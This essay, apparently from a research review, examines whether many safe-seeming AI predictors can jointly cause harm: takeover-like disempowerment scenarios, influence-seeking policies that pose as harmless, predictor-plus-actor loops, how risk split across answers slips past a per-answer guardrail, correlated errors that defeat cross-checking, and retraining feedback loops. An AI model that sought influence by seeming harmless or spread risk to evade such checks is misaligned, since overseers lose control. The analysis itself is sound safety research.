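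Critch's main story begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind, so nearly all companies automate. Automated companies in construction, utilities and manufacturing then trade more and more with each other, until they need nothing from anyone else. Regulators lose track of them, and because goods are cheap and plentiful, harm is hard to prove in court. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

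Critch then changes the details of the story, but the ending stays the same. In one version, companies automate engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules have to relax them or lose importance. He concludes that competitive pressure acts as a control loop that keeps the world moving towards faster production, whoever takes each step. Aligning or shutting down one company may therefore not be enough, and he thinks it may even be harder than changing that structure.

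Several steps in this story need goal-directed AI. The automated companies negotiate, build factories and defend them, and their objectives come from tuning that rewarded productive business practices. Requirement 3.36, LawZero's ban on training by consequences, would rule out that kind of tuning for a predictor. But the competitive pressure would remain, because a company that refuses to use accurate forecasts can fall behind, just like one that refuses automated managers.

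Critch also tells a story in which the AI only reports. Two countries each build a system that detects attacks by the other, and each publicly orders a human team to retaliate if its system detects one. One system wrongly reports an attack, and the resulting war kills everyone. The detector needs no goal for this to happen. LawZero's safety case would exclude the false report as an honest mistake. Critch agrees that more reliable detectors would help, but he considers the policy of answering threats with threats an equally essential cause.

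One objection to the production story is that software would not let a company's shareholders suffocate if it truly served them. It would warn them, and they would press their governments to act. Critch's ending therefore requires either that the software fails to serve them or that people who would all prefer to slow down cannot agree to do so.

The strength of the competitive pressure also matters. Suppose a company's growth rate is proportional to the share of income it reinvests, and one company reinvests 95 percent while its rivals reinvest everything. When the rivals have grown 1,000-fold, it has grown 1,000^0.95, or about 700-fold. It is still a large company, so spending a modest amount on human interests need not put it out of business. Competition is harsher where customers take only the best offer. A lender whose loans cost slightly more may lose nearly all its customers.

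*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence through existing trends and incentives, without a single transformative advance in AI. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states need people to work, pay taxes and fight. AI that replaces people in these roles weakens the second reason, and as people lose economic power, they may also find it harder to use their votes.

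Pure predictors could produce only part of this effect, because replacing workers and soldiers takes systems that act. But they could still replace human judgement. A bank with 500 loan officers cannot easily adopt a rule that most of them find cruel, because some would resign and others would quietly make exceptions. If the bank replaces them with one model and an automatic cut-off, it loses this restraint on its own goals, even though the model has no goal.

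*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for all assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress paused, institutions would have more time to adapt. This is a serious problem for scenarios that end with AI replacing nearly all human labour, but less serious for harms that need only ordinary prediction, such as every lender refusing the same firm.

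### Predictors in the hands of people with targets

Competition needs some measure of success, and people can manipulate measures. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano gives the example of persuading Bob to vote for Alice. Someone could try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a good predictive model of Bob and search for the message most likely to win him over. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would be good for the country is much harder, because no quick test shows whether it worked.

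Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. Society will get better at reducing reported crime, for example, but not necessarily at preventing crime. At first people will notice when a measure goes wrong and improve it. As the world becomes more complicated, they will increasingly need machine learning to do that too, and it will again optimize something easy to measure. Eventually millions of systems, each optimizing a simple target, will obstruct attempts at reform. There may be no clear moment when everyone recognises that things have gone wrong.

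The model of Bob could be goal-free. Christiano's argument requires a measurable target and a search over actions, and people can supply both. Suppose a police chief must cut reported burglaries by 10 percent. She asks a predictor about 1,000 policies and learns that better patrols have a 40 percent chance of meeting the target, while making burglaries harder to report has a 95 percent chance. Both answers are honest. If her job depends on meeting the target, she has a reason to choose the policy that hides burglaries. The guardrail would not stop her unless somebody had listed misleading crime figures as a harm.

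LawZero's design offers a partial remedy because it separates records of claims from facts. The chief could also ask whether burglaries themselves would fall. If Scientist AI can answer such questions reliably, it would make hard-to-measure goals easier to pursue, and Christiano expects machine learning to fall short on those goals. But somebody has to ask the question and reward officials according to the answer, and an official who is about to meet her target has little reason to ask.

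The search can also become an automatic part of the system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points to actor-critic algorithms, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward will follow from a situation. The actor chooses actions and learns to prefer those that lead to situations where the critic predicts high reward.

Suppose action A earns 5 points now and nothing afterwards, while action B earns nothing now but leads to a situation from which the critic predicts 10 points. If the actor counts future points at 90 percent of their value, the scores are

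A: 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 5

B: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

In an actor-critic system, the actor looks only one step ahead, yet it chooses the action that leads to better results later. The critic chooses no actions and is trained only to make its predictions more accurate. Together they can plan over long periods, which neither does alone.

Hammond and colleagues give a more worrying example from chemistry. One narrow system plans experiments, another predicts the properties of molecules, and a third synthesises compounds. Together, they could form an automated workflow that designs dangerous chemicals far beyond what any of them could produce separately. The second system could be a pure predictor, with the goal coming from whoever set up the workflow.

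Bengio and colleagues agree that a loop built around a predictor can act as an agent. They disagree with the population-level view about whether the safety case for the predictor has to cover that loop.

### What tests of single models can miss

So far, people have supplied the goals, but Hammond and colleagues also consider whether a group of AI systems could acquire a goal that nobody gave it. They call behaviour "emergent" when a group shows it but its members do not show it individually, and they distinguish this from mere accumulation. A million copies of a lending model all making the same mistake would be an accumulation. Mound-building by a termite colony is emergent, because a single termite may be unable to build a mound.

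Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's approach, we can attribute a goal to a group whenever doing so helps predict what the group will do. For example, it may be useful to say that a termite colony wants to build a mound, even if it is pointless to say this of a single termite. The same approach can be applied to a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only increases engagement or filters out unwanted posts, but together they could systematically shift users' political views.

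Moderation by pure predictors could make online discussion angrier, even if the predictors have no preference about politics. A model could estimate the probability that a user will reply to each post, and a short program could show the posts with the highest probabilities first. If angry posts get the most replies, users will see more of them, and writers who want an audience will learn to write them.

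Hammond and colleagues admit that all this is speculative. Emergent agency was the only one of their seven risk factors without a case study. They knew of simple robots, inspired by termites, that build large structures without central coordination, but as of early 2025 they knew of no collective agency among advanced AI agents, and none of any kind that posed an obvious risk.

Christiano describes a different mechanism, which depends more heavily on goals. Training searches through a huge number of policies, and some of them may seek influence. These would score well, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. If people then try to give more influence to systems that seem harmless, they reward policies for seeming harmless. This mechanism requires goal-directed policies inside the AI, so LawZero's reply to the inner-optimizer objection applies to it. Christiano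 thinks that avoiding end-to-end optimization may help prevent such policies from emerging.

But he also lists corrupt bureaucracies and companies obsessed with growth as patterns that seek influence. He thinks the danger is the same if the reasoning happens across an economy instead of inside one computer. A company obsessed with growth would find an honest predictor very useful, and the predictor's lack of a goal would not restrain the company.

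*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery et al., 2024) provides the best experimental evidence of group behaviour that tests of single models miss. In its experiments, language models played a naming game. In each round, two models picked a name from the same list and earned a reward if their choices matched. Each model had access to a record of its own past rounds, including both players' choices and payoffs. Nobody told the models which name to prefer or asked the group to agree, but populations still settled on a shared name.

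With two equally good names, each should win about half the time. Ashery and colleagues ran populations 40 times for each of four pairs of names:

| Names available | Name that won more often | Runs won, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Q and M | M | 40 |
| X and Y | X | 40 |
| Alice and Bob | Alice | 40 |
| F and J | F | 24 |

If both names were equally likely to win, one of them would win all 40 runs about once in 550 billion sets of 40, so three of these results are almost certainly not luck. The fourth could be, because a split at least as uneven as 24 to 16 would happen by chance about 27 percent of the time.

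These results matter only if the models did not already favour the winning names when tested alone. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, report the main finding as strong collective biases that appeared even when individuals were unbiased. But when Ashery and colleagues let the models choose from the whole alphabet, models with no memory of earlier rounds already preferred A, and the groups adopted that preference.

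A group of models whose first choices are unbiased might still be biased because of how the models respond to experience. For example, a model with no history might choose Q and M equally often, but be slightly more likely to switch to M after a failed round than to switch to Q. A test of its first choice would not detect this. In a group, each switch makes M more common and improves the chance that the next model to choose M will be rewarded. Ashery and colleagues simulated a theoretical version of the game 10,000 times with 24 players, and groups with a stronger built-in bias reached agreement faster.

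This is close to a laboratory example of system-level optimization. Populations of models reached the same small target, agreement on M, in every run, although no model was trying to spread M. The result only partly answers the reviewer who asked Flint for an AI example, because the payoffs gave each model something to aim for, even if it was not the outcome the group reached.

Scientist AI would play this game differently because it would have no payoff to pursue and no memory between questions. Lee and colleagues raise a related doubt about populations in general, arguing that a genuine society of AI agents needs sustained interaction among members with their own objectives. They say that chatbots serving billions of users do not qualify, because the chatbots form no lasting relationships and do not influence one another over time. Lee and colleagues also criticise the naming game for using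 models that were nearly all alike.

A million predictors that answer private questions would not count as a society on this view. But predictors can influence each other without exchanging messages, as when the bakery's closure enters the data that other banks use to train their models. The predictors need no memory for this to happen, because the closure is recorded in the data. The naming game shows that testing each model on its own is not enough to rule out a collective bias, but it does not show that this indirect influence would produce one, since it tests a much more direct kind of interaction.

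### Can bounded parts make a safe whole?

The engineer Eric Drexler gave the most developed reply to these worries in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that advanced AI could be a growing collection of services rather than agents. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources, such as translating a document, proposing a design or checking a design for faults. Developers could combine these services to do whatever a general agent could do, including develop better services, without having to build a system with its own long-term goal for the world.

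Drexler does not assume that every service is trustworthy. Developers can put the same question to several systems with different designs and training, and have other systems check the answers for errors. The systems would have to coordinate to deceive the developers, who can make coordination difficult by controlling the information each system receives. A population of systems can therefore be safer than any single member, which proponents of the population-level case tend to overlook.

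Flint's definition partly supports Drexler. Flint classes a network that identifies faces as an AI system but not an optimizing system, and a chain of such services with a beginning and an end need not be one either. If somebody corrupts a document halfway through the chain, the final translation is wrong and nothing corrects it. A system can overcome disturbances only if its current state affects what it does next. Anyone who claims that a population of predictors is steering the world should therefore be able to identify that feedback, such as loan refusals that change the data for the next model.

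But bounded services can form loops, as the actor and the critic do. Such a loop runs for as long as somebody keeps it going, even though each service in it remains bounded. Drexler's argument is most convincing when one developer designs the whole combination, knows where the outputs go and can stop the process.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety emerges from how a system's components interact, so the combination needs its own analysis. An inspector can test a valve to find out how reliable it is, but cannot tell from the valve alone whether a nuclear plant is safe.

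One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. The probable cause was a false signal from the landing legs as they unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew the legs could generate this signal, and it was not a fault. The software treated the signal as evidence of landing, as its specification required, and switched off the engines while the spacecraft was still above the surface. More reliable legs or software would not have saved it, because both worked as specified.

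Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Someone has to work out what the whole system must never do, constrain its parts accordingly, and get enough feedback to know whether the constraints are working. She does not conclude that combining parts is always dangerous. Bounded services can help, because engineers can predict the behaviour of a limited part more easily. But safety cases for the individual services do not establish that the combination is safe.

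This narrows the disagreement with Drexler to whether anyone is in charge of how the parts work together. A spacecraft has a project team responsible for how its legs and software interact. If 40 banks buy credit models from five vendors, each vendor can test its own model and each bank can check its own losses, but none of them has the data or authority to control how all 40 respond to the same forecast.

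## Does a guarantee for one predictor cover many copies?

Forty banks that use AI credit models might all run the same network on 40 servers, use separately trained networks, or use models that read one another's forecasts. LawZero's theorem applies differently to each case, though people would call all three "many predictors".

### Identical copies

In principle, the theorem covers identical copies of one frozen predictor. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, so 40 copies serving 40 banks are equivalent to one predictor answering all the banks' questions. The theorem is about a complete rule for responding to every possible question, however many computers run it. Copying also doesn't raise the chance that training went wrong, because there was only one training run.

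But copying does affect whether the predictor counts as dangerous. More copies answer more questions, so the total added risk could stay under the limit, A_safe, when one bank uses the predictor and exceed it when 40 do.

Even a predictor that matched the posterior exactly could exceed A_safe over the whole deployment, because the guardrail checks each answer against α but not the total. In Remark 5.28, Bengio and colleagues therefore assume that such a predictor would stay under A_safe. If this assumption is false, most predictors close to the posterior are presumably dangerous too. R_shell, the largest dangerous fraction in any loss band, would then be near 1, and the theorem would guarantee almost nothing. The paper's simpler result for unlimited computing power needs the same assumption.

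### How acceptable answers add up

Take a harm with a baseline probability of one in a million, or log-odds of about −13.8. Each answer adds 0.001 to the log-odds. If α is 0.1, every answer is a hundred times below the threshold. After 10,000 answers, if the effects add, the log-odds are

−13.8 + 10,000 × 0.001 = −3.8,

which is a probability of about 2.2 percent. The odds of harm have grown about 22,000-fold, although the guardrail assessed every answer correctly.

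If 100 institutions split the same answers equally, each releases 100 answers and adds 0.1 to the log-odds. If each has its own safety case with A_safe set at 0.1, all 100 stay within their limits, but their combined addition is 100 times the limit.

The combined effect need not equal the sum of the individual effects. If ten thousand people ask the same question, together they may learn little more than the first person did. But pieces of information that are harmless separately may become dangerous when somebody combines them.

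The guardrail can also miss a risk when two answers each create the same one. Its assessment of one answer is based on the system treating all other questions as usual. Suppose two answers each supply the missing step of a dangerous procedure, and the chance of harm is 1 percent if either is released and one in a million if neither is. When the guardrail checks the first answer, the estimated chance of harm is 1 percent with or without it, because the second will be released anyway. The added risk is therefore zero for the first answer and, by the same reasoning, for the second. Yet releasing both instead of neither raises the log-odds of harm by about 9.2. Such duplication becomes more likely when many copies answer differently worded questions.

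One way to avoid this is to compare each answer with a baseline in which the system releases nothing further. Let *L*ₖ be the log-odds of harm if the system releases its first *k* answers and then stops. For a fixed list of *N* answers,

*L*_N − *L*₀ = (*L*₁ − *L*₀) + (*L*₂ − *L*₁) + … + (*L*_N − *L*_N₋₁),

so the individual increases sum exactly to the total. In the example, the first answer would count for the full 9.2, and the guardrail would withhold it. Real users choose later questions in light of earlier answers, which makes these quantities harder to estimate. Bengio and colleagues say that a concrete deployment must establish some relation between single answers and the total, but they do not supply one.

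### A shared risk budget

With such a relation, operators could treat A_safe as a budget and divide it among the answers. Bengio and colleagues mention either setting a fixed limit per answer or subtracting each answer's added risk from the budget until nothing is left.

Both can be expensive. With A_safe at 0.1 and 10,000 questions, the fixed limit is 0.00001 per answer. The cost then depends on how the risk is spread:

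| Rule | 10,000 answers that each add 0.001 | 9,900 answers that add 0.000005 and 100 that add 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit per answer | Releases none | Releases 9,900 |
| Running account | Releases 100 | Releases 100 to 9,950, depending on the order |

A budget disrupts little of the service if a few questions carry most of the risk, but it shuts down nearly all of it if the risk is spread evenly. A malicious user could also exploit the running account by asking 100 risky questions at the start, which would use up the budget for everyone else.

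Copies at different institutions would have to share the same account, because if each of 100 institutions kept its own budget of 0.1, the total could again reach 10. Resetting the account after every conversation, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work, would let the total grow with the number of conversations.

The guardrail would also have to detect tiny increases in risk. At the fixed limit, it would have to detect a one-in-a-million harm becoming more probable by one in 100 billion. If it underestimated each answer's risk by 0.001, the account could stay at zero over 10,000 answers while the true log-odds rose by 10. Bengio and colleagues recommend setting α conservatively to allow for estimation error, but a margin adequate for one answer may be far too small for 10,000.

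### Separate training runs

Let δ be the chance that one training run produces a dangerous predictor. If *m* runs are independent, the chance that at least one of them produces a dangerous predictor is

1 − (1 − δ)^*m*.

If each of *m* = 500 independent runs has a probability δ = 0.001 of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 39 percent. With δ at 1 in 5 million, that chance is about 1 in 10,000. A guarantee for one run therefore remains useful for many runs only if δ is much smaller than 1/*m*.

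Real runs are unlikely to be independent, because developers share data, code and network designs. In the extreme case, either all 500 predictors are dangerous or none is. The chance of getting at least one dangerous predictor then falls to 0.1 percent, but if any predictor is dangerous, every institution has a dangerous one.

Using independent predictors instead of identical ones raises the risk of some harms and lowers the risk of others. Suppose three predictors each have a 1 percent chance of missing a hazard. If one miss is enough for a disaster, the risk is about 3 percent with independent predictors and 1 percent with identical ones. If the disaster happens only when all three miss the hazard, the risk is one in a million with independent predictors and still 1 percent with identical ones.

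### Predictors that react to one another

The theorem doesn't cover different predictors that respond to each other, because it treats everything except one predictor's answers as part of the surrounding world. For example, a bank's guardrail would have to forecast how a rating agency's predictor will react to the bank's published numbers. If the agency's predictor does the same, each has to predict a system that is predicting it. The bank's estimate may also become outdated as soon as the agency installs a new version.

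Identical copies avoid part of this problem. If one copy's answer becomes part of a question to another, the same rule produces both answers, and the definition of a dangerous deployment already includes the exchange. If the two predictors are different, proving that each is safe separately does not prove that the exchange between them is safe.

### One blind spot in every copy

The safety case assumes that serious harm requires many coordinated errors, but when a predictor is copied, the copies can all repeat a single unintentional error, which then looks coordinated. If one bank's predictor misclassifies a new kind of fraud as harmless, that bank loses some money, but if 40 banks run the same predictor, the fraudster can use the same trick on all of them.

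If this mistake comes from imperfect training, the safety case at least accounts for it, because the predictor has departed from the posterior. But if the training data contain no sign of the fraud, the posterior itself is wrong, and more training would bring every predictor closer to the same mistake. Separate training runs would produce different random training errors, but if they used the same data and prior they would still tend toward this mistake, because the design gives each question a single correct answer.

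### How much language models share errors

The available evidence on how much predictors share their errors comes from ordinary language models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 estimation questions, where answers can be wrong by several powers of ten. They split each error into the model's average error on that question and the variation from one answer to the next, which is the only part that averaging many answers can remove.

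For a typical model, the average error on each question accounted for about 91 percent of the variance. If ρ is this share, *N* answers are worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Thirty answers from one model were therefore worth about 1.1, and 30 from different models about 1.65. In practice, teams of 30 copies reduced the error of a single copy by a median of 1.7 percent. Unbiased and independent answers would have reduced it by 74 to 79 percent.

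After the copies discussed their answers for three rounds, their disagreement had shrunk by 93 percent, but the error they shared had barely changed. Discussion therefore made the shared error harder to see, because agreement could look like accuracy. But most of these models were small, and the experiment does not show why they make the same errors.

Larger samples of models show the same pattern on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where two models were both wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different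 designs.

This is a problem for any plan to have one model check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to judge the answers of less accurate ones, it overestimated their accuracy because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. Scientist AI's guardrail could have the same weakness even if it used a separately trained predictor, which may make many of the same mistakes as the first.

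The evidence from forecasts of real events is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 60 percent chance and it happens, both are off by 40 points, although neither has made a mistake. But Spiro cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which suggests that chance does not explain all of it. He found no sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters, though his test would probably have missed a small effect.

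Other kinds of forecasting models also share errors. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), a combined forecast of COVID-19 cases in the United States improved on a simple baseline by 34 percent. If the models it combined had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, the improvement would have been 97 percent.

Some models are more independent than others. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five language models on 500 everyday calculations and found that their failures had correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65, so each model solved some problems that others got wrong. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) reports that the strongest off-the-shelf models gave very similar forecasts in a tournament, while Grok 4 and a specially trained model differed more from the rest.

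Buyers may be able to measure such differences before relying on them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the raw outputs of 38 models by how well they compressed together. Pairs whose outputs had less in common tended to fail together less often, even after accounting for ability and similarity of meaning. A measure like this would be more informative than counting vendors.

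### When a more accurate model makes the group worse off

Sharing a model can do damage even when nothing unusual happens. Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on one algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for both firms. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

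An invented case with three candidates shows what can go wrong. One candidate is excellent, and the other two are worth nothing to either firm. A firm's own list ranks the excellent candidate first 70 percent of the time, second 15 percent and third 15 percent. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 80 percent of the time, second 10 percent and third 10 percent.

If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the excellent candidate whenever she is first or second on the shared list, which is 90 percent of the time. If both make their own lists, the first firm finds her 70 percent of the time. When it misses her, it removes one of the weak candidates, and the second firm then picks her with probability 0.70 + 0.15/2 = 0.775. The total is

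0.70 + 0.30 × 0.775 ≈ 0.93.

The less accurate lists do better together because the second firm judges the candidates independently. But neither firm gains by being the only one to give up the algorithm. If one firm did so, its chance of hiring her would fall from 45 percent to about 43 percent. Each firm also does better with the algorithm if the other makes its own list, so both adopt it and both end up worse off.

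Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on the lists' errors, there is always a more accurate algorithm that has this effect, though not every more accurate algorithm does. In the example, an algorithm that put the excellent candidate first or second 95 percent of the time would do better than the separate lists.

### The costs of diversity

Raghavan has since argued, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), that critics exaggerate the dangers of monoculture. One of the critics' worries is that a shared algorithm shuts some people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-third chance of getting no job, whether or not the firms share a ranking.

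The earlier study by Kim and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. In their simulated job market, each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' preferences were unrelated, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. With language models chosen at random, about 20 percent got none, and if every firm used the same model, 75 percent would get none. Hedden and Raghavan would answer that an extra interview is often worth little unless it changes who gets the job.

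Their reply is less reassuring for loans. They acknowledge that when every firm accepts anyone above a fixed score, a person is more likely to be accepted somewhere if the firms use different algorithms. A bank uses a fixed cutoff like this when it rejects every applicant with a predicted default risk above 10 percent. If it refuses the bakery a loan, that loan doesn't automatically go to another applicant.

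Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of independent information more seriously. In principle, one system containing all the different algorithms could perform at least as well as separate firms using them, but they doubt that this is practical. They also note that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when everyone uses one algorithm, since its ranking directly determines the results. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. That result is an average, so it could still allow for a rare disaster in which every copy fails together.

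Diversity can also mean using weaker models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) argues that this can be worthwhile, because strong models that make the same errors add little to each other. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6 percent relative to teams of copies. But none of their 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than copies of the best model.

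Diversity has another drawback for predictors like Scientist AI. Each additional training run could produce a dangerous predictor, and developers have to examine each resulting predictor separately. Covering different blind spots would also require different data or priors, so a safety case for one predictor would not automatically apply to another.

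## What happens when predictors are retrained on a world they have changed?

Banks have to update their credit models periodically, and the new data include the results of loans the old models helped decide. Suppose a model overestimates the risk that a florist will default, so her bank charges her a higher interest rate. The higher payments strain her business, she defaults, and her default enters the data for the next model.

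Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives medical examples of both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. Retraining on these results would raise the first model's estimates of the risk of death and lower the second model's estimates of the risk of readmission.

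### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Most machine learning theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped this assumption. They describe the world by a distribution map, which gives the data that would result from deploying each possible model. They then define two ways in which a model can be the best one:

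- A model is performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that result from deploying it. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when every model is scored on the data that result from its own deployment.

One of their examples is a biased coin. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose it lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2*f*, where *f* is the published forecast of heads. The stable forecast is 0.75, because the coin then lands heads 75 percent of the time. But if we score forecasts by squared error, the optimal forecast is about 0.83, which is wrong because the coin then lands heads only about 77 percent of the time. Its average error is still slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188), because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

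The optimal forecaster uses its forecasts to influence the coin. Training a model towards the optimal forecast rewards it for what its forecasts cause, which Requirement 3.36 of LawZero's safety case forbids. Ordinary retraining does not reward this, because each round only fits the model to existing data.

A stable model is nearly as accurate as the optimal one if the world responds weakly to forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable error measures, the largest possible gap between a stable model and an optimal one is proportional to the strength of the response. Stable models are also easier to recognise. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that developers can check whether a model is stable using only data gathered after they deploy it. They would have to learn how the world responds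 to many different models to find the optimal one.

### When retraining settles down

Suppose a region has 1,000 small firms, of which 10 would fail in a normal year. One lender starts to use forecasts. The more failures it expects, the higher the interest rates it charges, so that

failures = 10 + 0.3 × forecast.

The first model, trained on normal years, forecasts 10 failures, but 13 firms fail. The lender retrains the model, which now forecasts 13, and 13.9 firms fail on average. The next forecasts are 13.9 and about 14.2, and later ones settle near 14.3, which is 10/0.7. From then on the forecast is right every year, and about four more firms fail each year than if the lender had never used the forecasts.

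Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition for this to happen. The sensitivity, ε, is how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, which is 0.3 for this lender. Two other quantities describe the error measure. The first, γ, is the least it can curve around the best model, and the second, β, limits how quickly its slope changes with the model or the data. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

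ε < γ/β,

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error of a single number, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges whenever ε is below 1.

Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation app forecasts whether a shortcut will be clear. If the app forecasts a clear road, everyone takes the shortcut and it jams, but if the app forecasts a jam, nobody takes the shortcut and it stays clear. An app that retrains on the previous day's traffic will be wrong every day, because neither forecast is stable.

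The basic theory also assumes that the world has no memory. In it, Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the environment reacts to each model as if nobody had deployed one before. On this assumption, failures in the region would return to 10 a year as soon as the lender stopped using its forecasts. But firms that have closed seldom reopen, so a real market could stay changed long after the loop has stopped. The survey also covers versions of the theory in which the world has a memory.

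### Several predictors learning together

Now suppose that five lenders forecast the same failures, and each adds 0.3 times its own forecast to the failures. They train on the same records, so they all make the same forecast. The forecasts in successive years are 10, 25, 47.5 and 81.25. Every year the lenders learn that they were too optimistic, and their corrections cause more failures.

| Lenders | Combined response to the forecasts | Failures per year once retraining settles |
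|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 14.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 100 |
| 4 | 1.2 | Does not settle |
| 5 | 1.5 | Does not settle |

Each lender would pass the test for a single predictor, because its own sensitivity is only 0.3. The group fails once the combined response reaches 1. Even a group that passes may be unsafe. With three lenders, retraining converges and every forecast becomes accurate, but ten times as many firms fail as in a normal year.

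The number of lenders matters only because it increases the combined response. If every lender bought its forecasts from one vendor and the combined response were still 1.5, the vendor's single model would produce the same sequence of forecasts as the five separate models.

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) develops a general theory of several learners whose models affect one another's data. It proves that exactly one stable set of models exists and that repeated retraining finds it. The proof requires well-behaved error measures and limits on how strongly the data respond to the models. Five lenders with a combined response of 1.5 are outside such limits.

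Narang and colleagues also study more sophisticated learners that take into account their own effects on the data. Their target is a Nash equilibrium, in which no learner could lower its error by changing its model while the others keep theirs. The researchers call this the more natural outcome as learning algorithms become more sophisticated. But a learner that lowers its error through its effect on the data is steering, like the forecaster who publishes 0.83 for the coin. Requirement 3.36 would prevent a Scientist AI predictor from learning this way, but it would not constrain a competitor's model.

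Several learners can also become unstable when their forecasts defeat themselves. Suppose five navigation apps forecast the delay on a road, and drivers avoid the road if the forecasts are high:

delay in minutes = 40 − 0.3 × (sum of the five forecasts).

If each app repeats the last delay it observed, the forecasts go 20, 10, 25, 2.5, 36.25, swinging further each time. If each app moves only halfway from its old forecast to the observed delay, they go 20, 15, 16.25 and soon settle at 16. But with more than ten apps, even half steps make the forecasts swing further each time.

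Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove results of this kind for a richer model, in which learners such as hedge funds predict the same outcome and push it in the opposite direction. If the learners update slowly enough, their models converge. But for any fixed speed of updating, a large enough combined influence can make the system chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting point eventually lead to very different paths. This can happen with one very influential learner or with many that each have little influence.

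Slower updating only slows the rise in the five lenders' forecasts, because the forecasts reinforce themselves. With half steps, they go from 10 to 17.5 to 26.9 and keep rising. Stopping the rise would require weakening the response to the forecasts, for example by limiting how much lenders can raise interest rates because of them.

### Drift, instability and optimization

Fybish and Susnjak distinguish changes that come from outside, such as an ageing population, from changes that a model's own deployment causes. In both cases the world drifts away from the model's training data, but neither kind of change shows that anything is optimizing. The second kind shows that the model has influence, but not that the influence pushes towards any particular outcome.

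Flint defines an optimizing system as one that returns to the same outcomes after a disturbance, which helps tell these cases apart. The market with five lenders does not meet this definition. If an accident adds one failure to this year's records, next year's failures rise by 1.5, and the gap keeps growing.

The market with one lender recovers from a bad forecast. If a faulty update makes the model forecast 30 failures, the next forecasts are 19, 15.7 and 14.7, on the way back to 14.3. By Flint's definition this loop optimizes in the same weak sense as his square-root program, although nobody wants 14.3 firms to fail. The number depends only on how firms respond to interest rates. If a regulator limited interest rates so that the response fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the loop would settle near 11.1 and nothing in it would resist the change.

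So a runaway loop can do great harm without optimizing for anything, while one that optimizes in Flint's sense may be fairly harmless and easy to redirect. An observer can tell which kind a market contains only by disturbing the loop, or waiting for an accident to disturb it, and seeing whether it returns to its earlier course.

### From one training run to the next

The real effects of Scientist AI's answers do not feed back into the current training run, but they may enter the dataset for the next one.

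No matter how many times predictors are retrained, training does not reward a predictor for distorting its forecasts to make next year's data easier to predict, because its training ends before those data exist. This holds as long as nobody keeps or drops predictors based on their results in use.

The sequence of training runs can still change the world. In the market with three lenders, failures rise from 10 to 100 a year even though training rewards no predictor for causing them.

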